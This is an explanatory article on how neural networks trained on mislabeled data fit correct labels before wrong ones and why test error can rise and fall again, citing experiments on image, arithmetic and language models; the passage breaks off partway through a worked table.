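# How neural networks learn correct labels before wrong ones, and why test error can rise in mid-training

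## Mislabeled data, memorization and a test error that falls twice

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine learning model's training data. When a neural network trains on such data for a long time, it usually fits the correctly labeled examples first and the mislabeled ones later. While it fits the mislabeled ones, its error on new examples often rises, and in some networks the error falls again with more training. Researchers call this pattern of fall, rise and second fall epoch-wise double descent.

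Wrong labels are common in large datasets, which often get their labels from paid crowd workers or from the text around an image on the web. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) cite reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong.

### Loss, error and whose labels count

In supervised training, an algorithm adjusts a network's numerical parameters until the network's outputs match the labels that people have attached to a set of inputs. A network that sorts images into K classes turns each image into K probabilities and predicts the class with the highest one. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of examples, works out how the loss (a measure of mismatch) would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

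θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇(average loss over the batch)

Here θ is the parameters and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. The labels don't change between epochs, so each time the network trains on a mislabeled example, the update moves the parameters towards producing the same wrong answer.

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which for one example equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the given label. Classification error measures only how often the top prediction differs from the label. If the network gives the labeled class a probability of 0.6, the prediction is right and adds nothing to the error, but the loss is 0.51. Raising the probability to 0.99 would reduce the loss to 0.01. As *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out, the optimizer can therefore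 keep lowering the loss after classification error on the training set has reached zero. On unseen data, the loss can rise while the error stays the same. For example, if the network already misclassifies an image and the probability of the correct class falls from 0.2 to 0.001, the loss on that image rises from 1.6 to 6.9. A rise in test loss is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a rise in test error.

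To study label noise, researchers usually take a dataset with good labels and corrupt a known fraction δ of them, called the noise rate. They then know which training examples are clean (correctly labeled) and which are mislabeled. The training algorithm uses only the given labels, so training error is the fraction of predictions that don't match those labels. A network that predicted the true class of every training example would have a training error of δ, and any network with a lower training error must have fitted some wrong labels.

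Test error is the share of unseen examples that the network classifies wrongly, and here the correct labels are the right yardstick, because the point of training is to predict the true class. For the simplest kind of noise the choice matters little. Suppose that a label is wrong with probability δ and that all K − 1 wrong classes are equally likely. A classifier with error e against correct test labels then has an error of

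δ + e · (1 − δK/(K − 1))

against noisy ones. With ten classes and a noise rate of 15%, a perfect classifier scores 15%, and a classifier with a true error of 10% scores about 23.3%. The relation is a straight line, and it slopes upward as long as δ is below (K − 1)/K, so a rise on one scale is a rise on the other. The formula fails when annotators favor particular mistakes. Noisy test labels then count the network as correct when it repeats those mistakes.

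### Kinds of label noise

Song and colleagues describe label noise with a transition matrix T, where T(i,j) is the probability that an example of true class i is labeled j. Under uniform, or symmetric, noise, T(i,i) = 1 − δ and every other entry in the row is δ/(K − 1). *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares this to labelers who assign labels at random.

In class-dependent noise, also called asymmetric noise, some labeling mistakes are more likely than others. An annotator is more likely to mistake a dog for a cat than for a fish, and may mistake a truck for an automobile when the picture is small. In the extreme case, called pair noise, all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label.

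With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the individual input, so a blurred photo of a truck is mislabeled more often than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats this as the better model of real annotation errors. It is also harder to simulate. A common method computes each example's flipping probability from its features and then draws the wrong label accordingly. Song and colleagues found that most methods for training on noisy labels assume noise that does not depend on the individual input.

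Under uniform or class-dependent noise, an image gives no clue to its assigned label beyond its true class. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, conclude that the noise therefore has no structure that a network can learn from the inputs. To reproduce which particular trucks are labeled "automobile", the network has to memorize those trucks one by one. But if annotators label most blurred trucks as automobiles, the network can learn this as a general rule and apply it to new images.

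A stated noise rate can be higher than the actual share of wrong labels, because some experimenters draw the replacement label from all K classes, including the correct one. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the expected share of changed labels as p − p/K for a nominal rate p. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 20% means an expected 18% of labels are wrong.

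### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that a low training error proves little. They trained standard image networks with every training label replaced by a random one, without changing the architecture or training settings. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small color training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The figures below come from runs without data augmentation, weight decay or dropout, which are commonly used to reduce overfitting.

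| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | original | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | original | 100.0% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | original | 99.53% | 59.80% |
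| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels do no better than guessing on test data, but their training accuracy is almost as high as with correct labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels even with both dropout and weight decay, although AlexNet, an older network, failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay on. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set at every noise level. The final test error rose steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, approaching 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes.

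The result contradicted a classical line of reasoning, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reconstructs. If these networks did well on new data because they could express only simple functions, their training error on random labels should have been high, but it was low. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labeling of n examples with d input features. The experiments show that ordinary training finds suitable weights, which the theorem does not guarantee.

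"Memorization" is the usual word for what the networks did, but authors use it loosely. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that many papers treat it as a synonym for "fitting". They prefer a definition by Vitaly Feldman, which compares training with and without a single example:

memorization of example i = P(the network predicts label i after training with example i) − P(the network predicts label i after training without it)

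A randomly flipped label gets a high memorization score once the network has fitted it, because nothing in the other examples would lead the network to that label. A wrong label that follows a common confusion may score low, because the network can learn the same confusion from the other examples. In this stricter sense, memorizing an example means fitting its given label through features unique to that example rather than through a pattern it shares with others.

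Leave-one-out scores require many training runs. A measure that takes less compute is the share of mislabeled examples for which the network predicts the wrong label it was given. Baygorrea and Gomes warn that this share does not start from zero, since a network that has memorized nothing will sometimes predict that label through an ordinary mistake.

### Epoch-wise double descent

Zhang and colleagues' results on partly corrupted labels describe networks at the end of training. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tracked test error throughout training and trained for much longer than most people do. They mainly used ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter, for up to 4,000 epochs on randomly cropped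 and mirrored images. In the epoch-wise experiments, they left the labels alone or corrupted 10%, 15% or 20% of them. They drew the wrong labels once, before training, and made sure that each was incorrect.

With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error curve depended on the width of the network. In the smallest networks, test error kept falling. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set by the end, it fell and then rose, so the best time to stop was partway through training. In large networks, it fell, rose, and then fell again in a second descent. This hump peaked around the point where training error came close to zero, when the network had fitted nearly all of the wrong labels along with the correct ones. In some runs, for example with 10% noise, test error was lower at the end of training than at the first minimum, so stopping when it first began to rise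 would have produced a worse network.

Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20% label noise using Adam, SGD and SGD plus momentum, each under three learning-rate schedules, and found double descent every time. The effect depended on noise, however. Among the settings they checked for epoch-wise double descent, their summary of results lists it in every image setting with at least 10% noise and in no image or translation setting without added noise.

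Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless doubt that label noise is the underlying cause. Their hypothesis uses effective model complexity, their term for the largest number of training examples that a given training procedure can fit with close to zero error. Longer training raises this number. Test error can rise when the number is about equal to the size of the training set, because the network can then only just fit the data. On this view, wrong labels matter only because they make the data harder to fit. They would expect the same test-error curve if labels were flipped by a fixed rule too intricate for the network to discover, even though nothing about those labels would be random. They did not test this, and they admit that they have no principled way to set the threshold for "close to zero" and do not fully understand how wide the range is in which test error can rise.

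The hypothesis also implies that stopping training while training error is still well above zero should prevent double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests this as a reason the related double descent over model size generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

### Two claims that can come apart

Accounts of these curves tend to conflate two claims, that a network fits clean examples before mislabeled ones and that the late memorization of wrong labels causes the hump in test error. The first can be true even if test error never rises.

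Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, report such a network. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% uniform noise and computed separate curves for clean and mislabeled examples. All three learned only the clean examples at first, for about 100 epochs in the two deeper networks and 300 in the shallowest, and all three later fitted the wrong labels about equally well. Their test curves had little in common:

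- In the network with six hidden layers, test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 and then fell.
- In the network with four, it did not rise.
- In the network with two, it rose and stayed up through a million epochs.

Late memorization was therefore not enough to produce a hump. The evidence is limited to one dataset and one family of networks, and the phases were identified from the loss, not the error. Kubo and colleagues consider their results consistent with the size regimes of Nakkiran and colleagues, but the match is imperfect because the smallest networks in Nakkiran's study were the ones without a rise.

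*Reason to Rote* (2025) calls the memorization of noisy labels benign, meaning it does not significantly impair predictions on clean, unseen inputs, and cites Zhang and colleagues among others in support. That is a generous reading of Zhang and colleagues' paper, in which final test error rose steadily with the noise rate. Part of that increase may have come from the loss of correct labels rather than the memorization of wrong ones, and test error at the end of training does not show how much each contributed.

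Test error can also rise late in training without added label noise. When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3 on the original ImageNet labels with no regularization, test accuracy reached 63.16% during training but had fallen to 59.80% by the end.

Networks do not always learn correct labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports networks that fitted noisy labels before clean ones, on modular arithmetic and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Those networks trained on the full dataset at every step instead of the usual small batches.

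## Evidence that correct labels are fitted first

Papers on label noise usually trace the finding that networks fit correct labels first to Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. Zhang and colleagues had recently shown that networks can fit random labels, which raised the possibility that networks also memorize real data example by example. Arpit and colleagues looked for differences between how networks learn real data and how they fit random labels. They used fully connected networks on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

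In one experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. The examples differed much less when the labels were random. They concluded that real data contain easy examples, which fit simple patterns that a network reliably learns within the first epoch.

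Adding training examples increased the time networks took to reach 100% training accuracy much more when some of the images were pure noise than when all were real. This would be expected if networks learn patterns, because a new real image is partly redundant once the network knows the pattern, while the network has to memorize each noise image separately. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made it harder for networks to fit random labels but barely affected their accuracy on real data.

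In the experiment that bears most directly on this order, Arpit and colleagues replaced 20% to 80% of the training labels with random ones and tracked accuracy on the training set and on held-out validation images. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell while the network fitted the rest of the training set. As it fell, a growing share of validation images lay so close to a class boundary that a change too small to notice would alter the prediction. Arpit and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was learning a more complicated function. They inferred that the network first learns the simple patterns in the real data and then fits the noise.

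They did not measure accuracy separately on clean and mislabeled examples, however, and overall training accuracy mixes the two:

training accuracy = (1 − δ) · a + δ · m

Here a is the share of clean examples for which the network predicts the given label, and m is the same share for mislabeled examples. If the noise rate δ is 20% and training accuracy is 79%, the network may have fitted about 99% of the clean examples and none of the mislabeled ones, or about 74% of the clean examples and all of the mislabeled ones. High validation accuracy makes the second possibility implausible, since a network that does well on unseen images should also do well on clean training images. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the network fits clean examples first, but later papers often present this inference as a direct observation. *ChronoSelect* (2025), which proposes a training method for noisy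 labels, credits Arpit and colleagues with showing empirically that clean examples are fitted first. It also credits them with the small-loss rule, which treats examples with consistently low loss as probably correctly labeled, but they did not test whether loss separates clean examples from mislabeled ones.

### Splitting the training curve

A more direct test plots the two groups separately. Researchers who planted the wrong labels themselves can calculate three curves as training proceeds:

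- the share of clean examples for which the network predicts the given label
- the share of mislabeled examples for which it predicts the wrong label it was given
- the share of mislabeled examples for which it predicts the true label

If the first curve rises before the second, the network has fitted the clean examples first, but it might not have learned anything about the mislabeled images yet. The third curve shows whether it has. When this curve is high, the network classifies most of the mislabeled images correctly, even though every update on them pushes it towards a different answer. It can only have learned the correct answer from other examples. Later, as the network memorizes the wrong labels, the third curve falls and the second rises.

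Baygorrea and Gomes trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST with uniform label noise for 200 epochs, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Their measures for mislabeled examples come from a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues. The table gives the exact values they report, averaged over the seeds.

| Noise rate | Mislabeled images classified correctly at epoch 5 | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch at which 10% of wrong labels were memorized | Epoch at which 50% were memorized | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
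|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the network predicted the planted wrong label for at most 3% of the mislabeled images. By epoch 200, it did so for 96% to 98%. Test accuracy peaked before the network had memorized 10% of the wrong labels, then fell substantially.

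The network still fitted correct labels first when only one label in five was correct. At this 80% rate of uniform noise, each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 9% of the images of a digit, so the correct label is still the most common. Baygorrea and Gomes also gave every training image a wrong label, drawn evenly from the nine incorrect classes. Test accuracy then stayed below chance from the first epoch and ended at 0.5%, because the network had learned not to predict the correct class. Early in training, the network learns whatever the labels of similar images have in common, which favors correct labels only if enough of them are present.

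The second curve also needs a baseline for wrong labels that the network predicts by chance. Baygorrea and Gomes estimate this chance level from how often the network predicts each class for images of a given true class, whether or not their labels are wrong. They then correct the memorized share M for the chance level c:

corrected share = (M − c) / (1 − c)

For uniform noise at rates up to 80%, the chance level after one epoch was at most 2.1%, and correcting for it hardly changed the epoch at which memorization appeared to begin. Under pair noise at a rate of 40%, the network gave 21.0% of the mislabeled images their wrong label after one epoch, but the chance level was 19.4% because the network was confusing each digit with the next one whether or not the image was mislabeled. Memorization seemed to reach 10% at epoch 1.8 without the correction and at epoch 6.9 with it.

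The second and third curves also do not have to add up to 100%, because the network can predict a class that is neither the true nor the given one. With 80% uniform noise, it did this for 36% of the mislabeled images at around epoch 16 and for 3% by the end. A fall in the third curve therefore shows that the network is predicting the true class for fewer mislabeled images, which can happen before it learns their wrong labels.

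### A longer run on CIFAR-10

Kubo and colleagues plotted the same curves for their three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are much harder to classify than handwritten digits. The largest network had six hidden layers of 512 to 2,048 units each. All three trained with Adam on batches of 512 images.

In the largest network, test loss rose from about epoch 100 to 7,000, while the network was memorizing the wrong labels. The network had fitted those labels well by the time test loss began to fall again, and test loss kept falling until training ended at epoch 100,000.

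Memorization took much longer than on MNIST, partly because Kubo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate Baygorrea and Gomes used. The epoch at which memorization begins in one study is therefore a poor predictor of when it will begin in another.

The two smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels about as closely, but neither showed a second descent within a million epochs. In the largest network, the second descent began slightly before the fit was complete, and the loss on the mislabeled examples kept falling a little afterwards. So fitting every label as closely as possible was not enough to produce a second descent, and the descent could begin without it.

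Kubo and colleagues plot test accuracy but don't give its values at the first minimum of test error or at the end of training. They identify the second descent from test loss, so the size of the recovery in accuracy is less certain than its timing. Fully connected networks also classify photographs poorly, even when trained on correct labels, as Zhang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

### Where clean and mislabeled images separate

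A network that has memorized a wrong label gives different answers for two images of the same kind, such as a frog labeled "frog" and a frog labeled "truck". Kubo and colleagues looked for the point at which its internal processing of such images diverges. For each hidden layer, they averaged the activations (the outputs of the layer's units) over all clean images of a class, and did the same for the mislabeled images of that class. They then compared the two averages, A and B, by their cosine similarity:

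similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

A value of 1 means the averages point in the same direction. Kubo and colleagues took the mean of this value over the ten classes.

The similarity fell as training went on, mostly in the layers near the output. In the two deeper networks, the averages began to separate at around epoch 1,000. In the shallowest network, they began to separate at around epoch 30,000, and the separation stayed weaker. In each network, the separation began when the loss on the wrong labels started to drop steeply. Kubo and colleagues suggest that the network places similar images close together in the early phase and must later pull some of them apart to give them different labels.

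Kubo and colleagues then compared the training images with test images. In the two deeper networks, test images that the network classified correctly had nearly the same average activations as clean training images. The activations of misclassified test images were closer to those of mislabeled training images. They read this as evidence of two pathways through the network, one for clean and one for mislabeled data. But part of the resemblance may come from how they grouped the images. The network gives both misclassified test images and memorized mislabeled images an output that differs from their true class, and activations close to the output largely determine that output.

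Kubo and colleagues cite a study by Gu and colleagues in which a fully connected network instead kept clean and mislabeled examples close together in its last layer. They attribute the difference to that network's smaller size and note that Gu and colleagues found greater separation in larger convolutional networks. Separation near the output also does not show that the network stores the wrong labels there. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, describe findings by Maini and colleagues that a small set of neurons scattered across the layers can be responsible for memorization.

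Kubo and colleagues also found one unit in the second hidden layer of the largest network whose activation grew to more than ten times the typical level in that layer. The growth began at about epoch 7,000, when the second descent began. The unit's average activation varied with an image's true class but hardly with its given label, even for mislabeled images. Kubo and colleagues propose that such a unit helps compress the general patterns into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to memorize wrong labels. The evidence for this is mainly that the unit's growth and the second descent began at about the same time. But similar units appeared in the smaller networks shortly before epoch 1,000,000 without a second descent.

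### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Evidence from more capable image networks is often less direct. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) describes ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of uniform noise. All of them improved on test images at first. Those trained with more noise learned more slowly early on and ended with lower test accuracy, even though accuracy on the given training labels approached 100%. This is the same kind of evidence that Arpit and colleagues reported, but from a newer architecture.

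Sharon and Dar compared ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design common in language models to images. Their experiments included CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, and most runs lasted 4,000 epochs. For each layer, they measured how similar its representations of a fixed set of images were at different epochs. In some layers, training divided into blocks of epochs within which the representations changed little. These blocks corresponded to three phases. The network first learned general features, then memorized mislabeled or unusual examples, and finally kept changing after it had fitted the whole training set.

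The phases were clearer in the vision transformer, whose layers changed at about the same time, than in ResNet-18, where only some layers showed them. They were also clearer with SGD than with Adam. These results suggest that memorization reorganizes some networks more abruptly than others. They are weaker evidence that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones, because Sharon and Dar marked the start of memorization by hand. They used the similarity diagrams to place it near the point where the error on mislabeled or unusual examples fell fastest.

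The early peak in validation accuracy that Arpit and colleagues relied on does not always appear. In an experiment in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), networks learned to tell cats from dogs with random labels on 20% of the training images. At the two larger of three network sizes, the deeper networks reached their lowest average test error only after they had fitted all the random labels. If those networks did learn from clean examples first, test error alone would not have revealed it.

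### A reversal that may be partly chance

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* describes networks that trained on the full dataset at every step and fitted wrong labels before correct ones. On MNIST with 5% label noise, the wrong labels' apparent lead lasted for one step, as each epoch was a single update. After the first epoch, accuracy was 10.87% on mislabeled examples, scored against their wrong labels, and 2.86% on clean ones. After the second, it was 6.47% and 46.29%, respectively.

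Even this lead for the wrong labels is about what chance would produce. A network that classifies 2.86% of images correctly puts the other 97.14% in one of nine wrong classes. If it treats mislabeled images like clean ones and the wrong labels are spread evenly, its predictions will match about 97.14/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels without any memorization. The same calculation at 20% label noise also gives 10.8%, and the measured value was 10.75%. The MNIST figures therefore do not show that the network fitted wrong labels first.

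The results on modular arithmetic are harder to explain this way. In this task, a network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must predict the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. With 113 possible answers, chance matches are rare, yet accuracy on the mislabeled examples rose earlier than accuracy on the clean ones. The difference appeared with several optimizers and was larger at lower noise rates.

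The proposed explanation compares how much the first updates reduce the loss of each example. At the start of training, reducing the loss on clean and mislabeled examples required partly conflicting changes to the parameters. The combined update still lowered the loss of both groups, but the reduction per mislabeled example was larger when there were few of them. In full-batch training, every update includes the same mislabeled examples, so their influence accumulates. With small batches, the mislabeled examples change from one update to the next, so the updates move the network less consistently towards any one wrong label.

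The task probably also matters. On modular arithmetic, networks often reach perfect training accuracy long before they do well on new problems, a delay known as grokking. Early in training, a network may be memorizing even the correct answers one by one. Correct labels would then lack the advantage they have on images, where similar inputs usually share a label.

### Language models

The clearest split curves for language models come from *Reason to Rote*, which trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 additions of two four-digit numbers. In 5% of the additions, every digit of the given answer was wrong, so the network could not get any part of it by adding correctly. The measurements are for the first digit of the answer.

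By training step 4,000, the network predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabeled additions. After step 5,000, this share fell as the network began to produce the wrong digits from the training data. Before this memorization started, accuracy on the mislabeled additions, scored against the correct answers, closely matched accuracy on additions the network had never seen, so the wrong labels had little effect on how it handled those problems up to that point. At the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved almost all new additions. Networks that answered questions by combining two facts about fictional people followed a similar course, and noise rates of 2% and 10% gave similar results.

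The network also kept computing correct answers for examples whose wrong labels it had memorized. The researchers tested this by applying the network's final output step to the activations of earlier layers. At an intermediate layer of the addition network, this gave the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabeled examples and the memorized wrong digit for about 10%. At the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. As in the fully connected networks that Kubo and colleagues studied, clean and mislabeled examples diverged mainly near the output.

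Arithmetic and artificial facts follow exact rules, and the noise rates were low. *Reason to Rote* cautions that general learning does not always come before memorization and gives grokking as a counterexample.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on large amounts of text is trained further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) summarizes a 2022 experiment by Tänzer and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to find names in text with noisy labels. They identified three phases, which they called fitting, settling and memorization. During memorization, the representations of mislabeled examples drifted, much as they did in Kubo and colleagues' image networks.

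The 2026 paper itself examines newer and larger models, with up to seven billion parameters, but mainly compares them after fine-tuning. In one task, the models judged whether reviews were positive or negative after training on data in which some of the labels had been reversed. Their test accuracy was:

| Model | No added noise | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
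| GPT-2 | 91.33% | 90.72% | 88.82% | 75.51% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.41% | 90.71% | 81.62% | 57.72% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.12% | 91.62% | 95.12% | 85.13% |

Reversing 20% of the labels lowered each model's test accuracy by less than four percentage points. Training may have ended before the models memorized many wrong labels, or they may have memorized them with little effect on other reviews. Final test accuracy is consistent with either explanation. Llama-2 was more accurate with 30% noise than with none, which suggests that some of the smaller differences are due to variation between runs.

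The fine-tuning method adds another uncertainty. Qwen2 and Llama-2 were trained with QLoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites Kim and colleagues (2024), who found that methods of this type were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%. They attribute this to a limited capacity to memorize. A model trained this way might learn from the clean examples first and never fit most of the wrong labels.

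## Why correct labels win early in training

Gradient descent treats every training label as correct, so any advantage for the correctly labeled examples has to come from the data. Inputs of the same class tend to resemble each other, and adjusting a network's parameters for one of them also changes its outputs for the others. If most of these inputs are correctly labeled, the effects of the correctly labeled ones on the parameters add up and outweigh those of the mislabeled ones.

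Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, worked out this argument in detail. They begin with two classes, labeled 0 and 1. The network computes a number h(x) for each input x, and a logistic function turns it into f(x), the predicted probability of class 1. With logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the gradient for one example is

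gradient = (f(x) − y) · ∇h(x)

The vector ∇h(x) gives the rate at which the output for x changes with each parameter. It depends on the input and the current parameters, but not on the label y. The label matters only through the residual, f(x) − y.

### How the majority prevails

The argument first needs similar inputs to have similar vectors ∇h. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin proved this for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and random initial parameters. If the units are linear, the angle between the two vectors equals the angle between the two inputs. For ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, an angle θ between the inputs gives an angle φ between the vectors, where

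cos φ = (1 − θ/π) · cos θ + sin θ / (2π)

Inputs 30° apart then have vectors about 37° apart, and inputs at right angles have vectors about 81° apart. Randomly initialized networks with up to five layers and 512 units per hidden layer followed the same or a similar relation. An update that raises the output for one handwritten seven therefore tends to raise the output for other sevens, especially those that look most like it.

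Before training, a wrong label roughly reverses an example's gradient. The network's output f(x) is around 0.5, so the residual is about −0.5 for a label of 1 and +0.5 for a label of 0. Two nearly identical images of a seven with different labels therefore have gradients of about the same size but in almost opposite directions. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin checked this on the zeros and ones of MNIST with 30% label noise and found that, for each class, the summed gradient of the mislabeled examples was almost 180° from that of the clean ones.

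Suppose a class has 100 very similar examples, 40 of them mislabeled. At the start, the clean examples contribute 60 × 0.5 = 30 units towards the correct label, and the mislabeled ones contribute 40 × 0.5 = 20 units against it. The net step is 10 units towards the correct label, compared with 50 if all 100 labels were correct, so the noise makes the step five times smaller but doesn't reverse it. In general, if a fraction δ of the examples is mislabeled, the gradient from the clean examples starts out (1 − δ)/δ times as large as the gradient from the mislabeled ones, and a fraction 1 − 2δ of the noise-free step remains.

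If, within each class, the mislabeled gradient stays exactly opposite to the clean one and α times as large throughout training, with α below 1, then each step of gradient descent is the same as a step on correctly labeled data with the learning rate multiplied by (1 − α)/(1 + α). The loss on the clean examples falls, and the loss on the mislabeled ones rises. This explains why networks often predict the true class of mislabeled images early in training, even though every update includes the wrong labels.

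With more than two classes, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin treat each output as a separate classifier that distinguishes one class from the rest. An untrained network gives each of C classes a probability of about 1/C. For the output of the true class, a clean example has a residual of size 1 − 1/C, while a mislabeled example has one of only 1/C. Under uniform noise, the ratio of the clean to the mislabeled gradient at that output is therefore about

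(C − 1)(1 − δ)/δ

With ten classes and 80% noise spread evenly over the wrong classes, the correct label is 2.25 times as common as any one wrong label. The correct labels therefore have the larger effect, even though they are only 20% of the total. At 90% noise, the ratio is 1 and the advantage disappears. Baygorrea and Gomes found that a network trained on MNIST fitted correct labels first at 80% noise but learned to avoid the true class when every label was wrong.

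### When the cancellation ends

The advantage shrinks as the network learns. Let p be the probability that it assigns to the true class, and treat all examples of that class as having the same ∇h. Each clean example then has a residual of size 1 − p, and each mislabeled one has a residual of size p in the opposite direction. Averaged over the class, the net push towards the true class is

(1 − δ)(1 − p) − δp = 1 − δ − p

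which vanishes at p = 1 − δ. With 20% noise, the clean examples contribute 0.40 and the mislabeled ones 0.10 at the start, when p is 0.5. At p = 0.7, the contributions are 0.24 and 0.14, and at p = 0.8 both are 0.16.

At this balance point, the network still classifies every example correctly, including the mislabeled ones. Its average loss on the given labels is 0.50, the lowest it can reach while giving the whole class the same prediction. To reduce the loss further, it has to use features that distinguish individual examples. By then, each mislabeled example has a residual of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a clean example.

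With ten classes and uniform noise, the balance point is again at a probability of 1 − δ for the true class, and the nine wrong classes share the rest. At 40% noise, the true class has a probability of 0.6 and each wrong class about 0.04. This wide margin helps explain how test error can fall far below the noise rate. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments, training accuracy at epoch 5 was 79.0%, 59.1%, 39.3% and 20.0% at noise rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A network that predicted the true class of every image would score almost the same. Accuracy does not show the predicted probabilities, though, so these figures are not a test of the balance point itself.

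Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin measured the gradients on the sevens and nines of MNIST. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, using SGD with batches of 256. Its error on the mislabeled examples, scored against their given labels, rose from 50% towards 100%, while its error on the clean examples fell. At the start, the gradient from the clean examples was about 1.5 times as large as the gradient from the mislabeled ones. This ratio then fell steadily, reaching about 1 at or before the first minimum of test error. Afterwards, the network fitted the wrong labels and test error rose.

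The paper gives two noise rates for this experiment, 40% with the results and 30% in the description of the setup. The starting ratio of 1.5 fits 40%, since 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A rate of 30% would give 2.3.

The ratio also declined in a convolutional network trained on all ten digits with 30% noise and in a nine-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. In both, the error on mislabeled examples rose during most of the early phase. Changing the width of the fully connected network from 32 to 2,048 units per layer did not change the order in which it learned correct and wrong labels. With kernel machines, which use fixed features, test error on sevens and nines also fell well below the 40% noise rate and later rose. Test error can therefore fall and then rise even when a model learns no new features.

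The assumption that clean and mislabeled gradients point in exactly opposite directions cannot explain the memorization that follows. If these gradients were also equal in size within each class, the total gradient would be zero and training would stop. Memorization can continue only because the gradients of similar examples overlap partly, not completely.

### Learning at two speeds

An example with partial overlap shows both phases. Suppose a class has 1,000 training examples whose true label is +1, but 20% are mislabeled as −1. The network initially predicts 0 for every example and trains with squared loss. The vectors ∇h of any two different examples have an inner product of 0.1, and each vector has an inner product of 1.1 with itself. The 0.1 comes from features that all the examples share, and the additional 1 comes from features unique to one example.

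If these vectors stay constant and the learning rate is very small, the prediction f(i) for example i changes at the rate

df(i)/dt = Σ k(i,j) · (y(j) − f(j))

where the sum runs over all training examples j, and k(i,j) is 1.1 when i and j are the same example and 0.1 otherwise. The average prediction approaches the average label at a speed of 1.1 + 999 × 0.1 = 101. Differences between examples change at a speed of only 1, because the shared contributions cancel. The network therefore learns what the examples have in common about 100 times faster than what distinguishes them.

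The average label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Measured in units of the slow time constant, the predictions are

f(i) = 0.6 · (1 − e^(−101t)) + (y(i) − 0.6) · (1 − e^(−t))

The last column of the table is for a new example of the same class, whose ∇h has an inner product of 0.1 with the ∇h of every training example.

| Time t | Clean example | Mislabeled example | New example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
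| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
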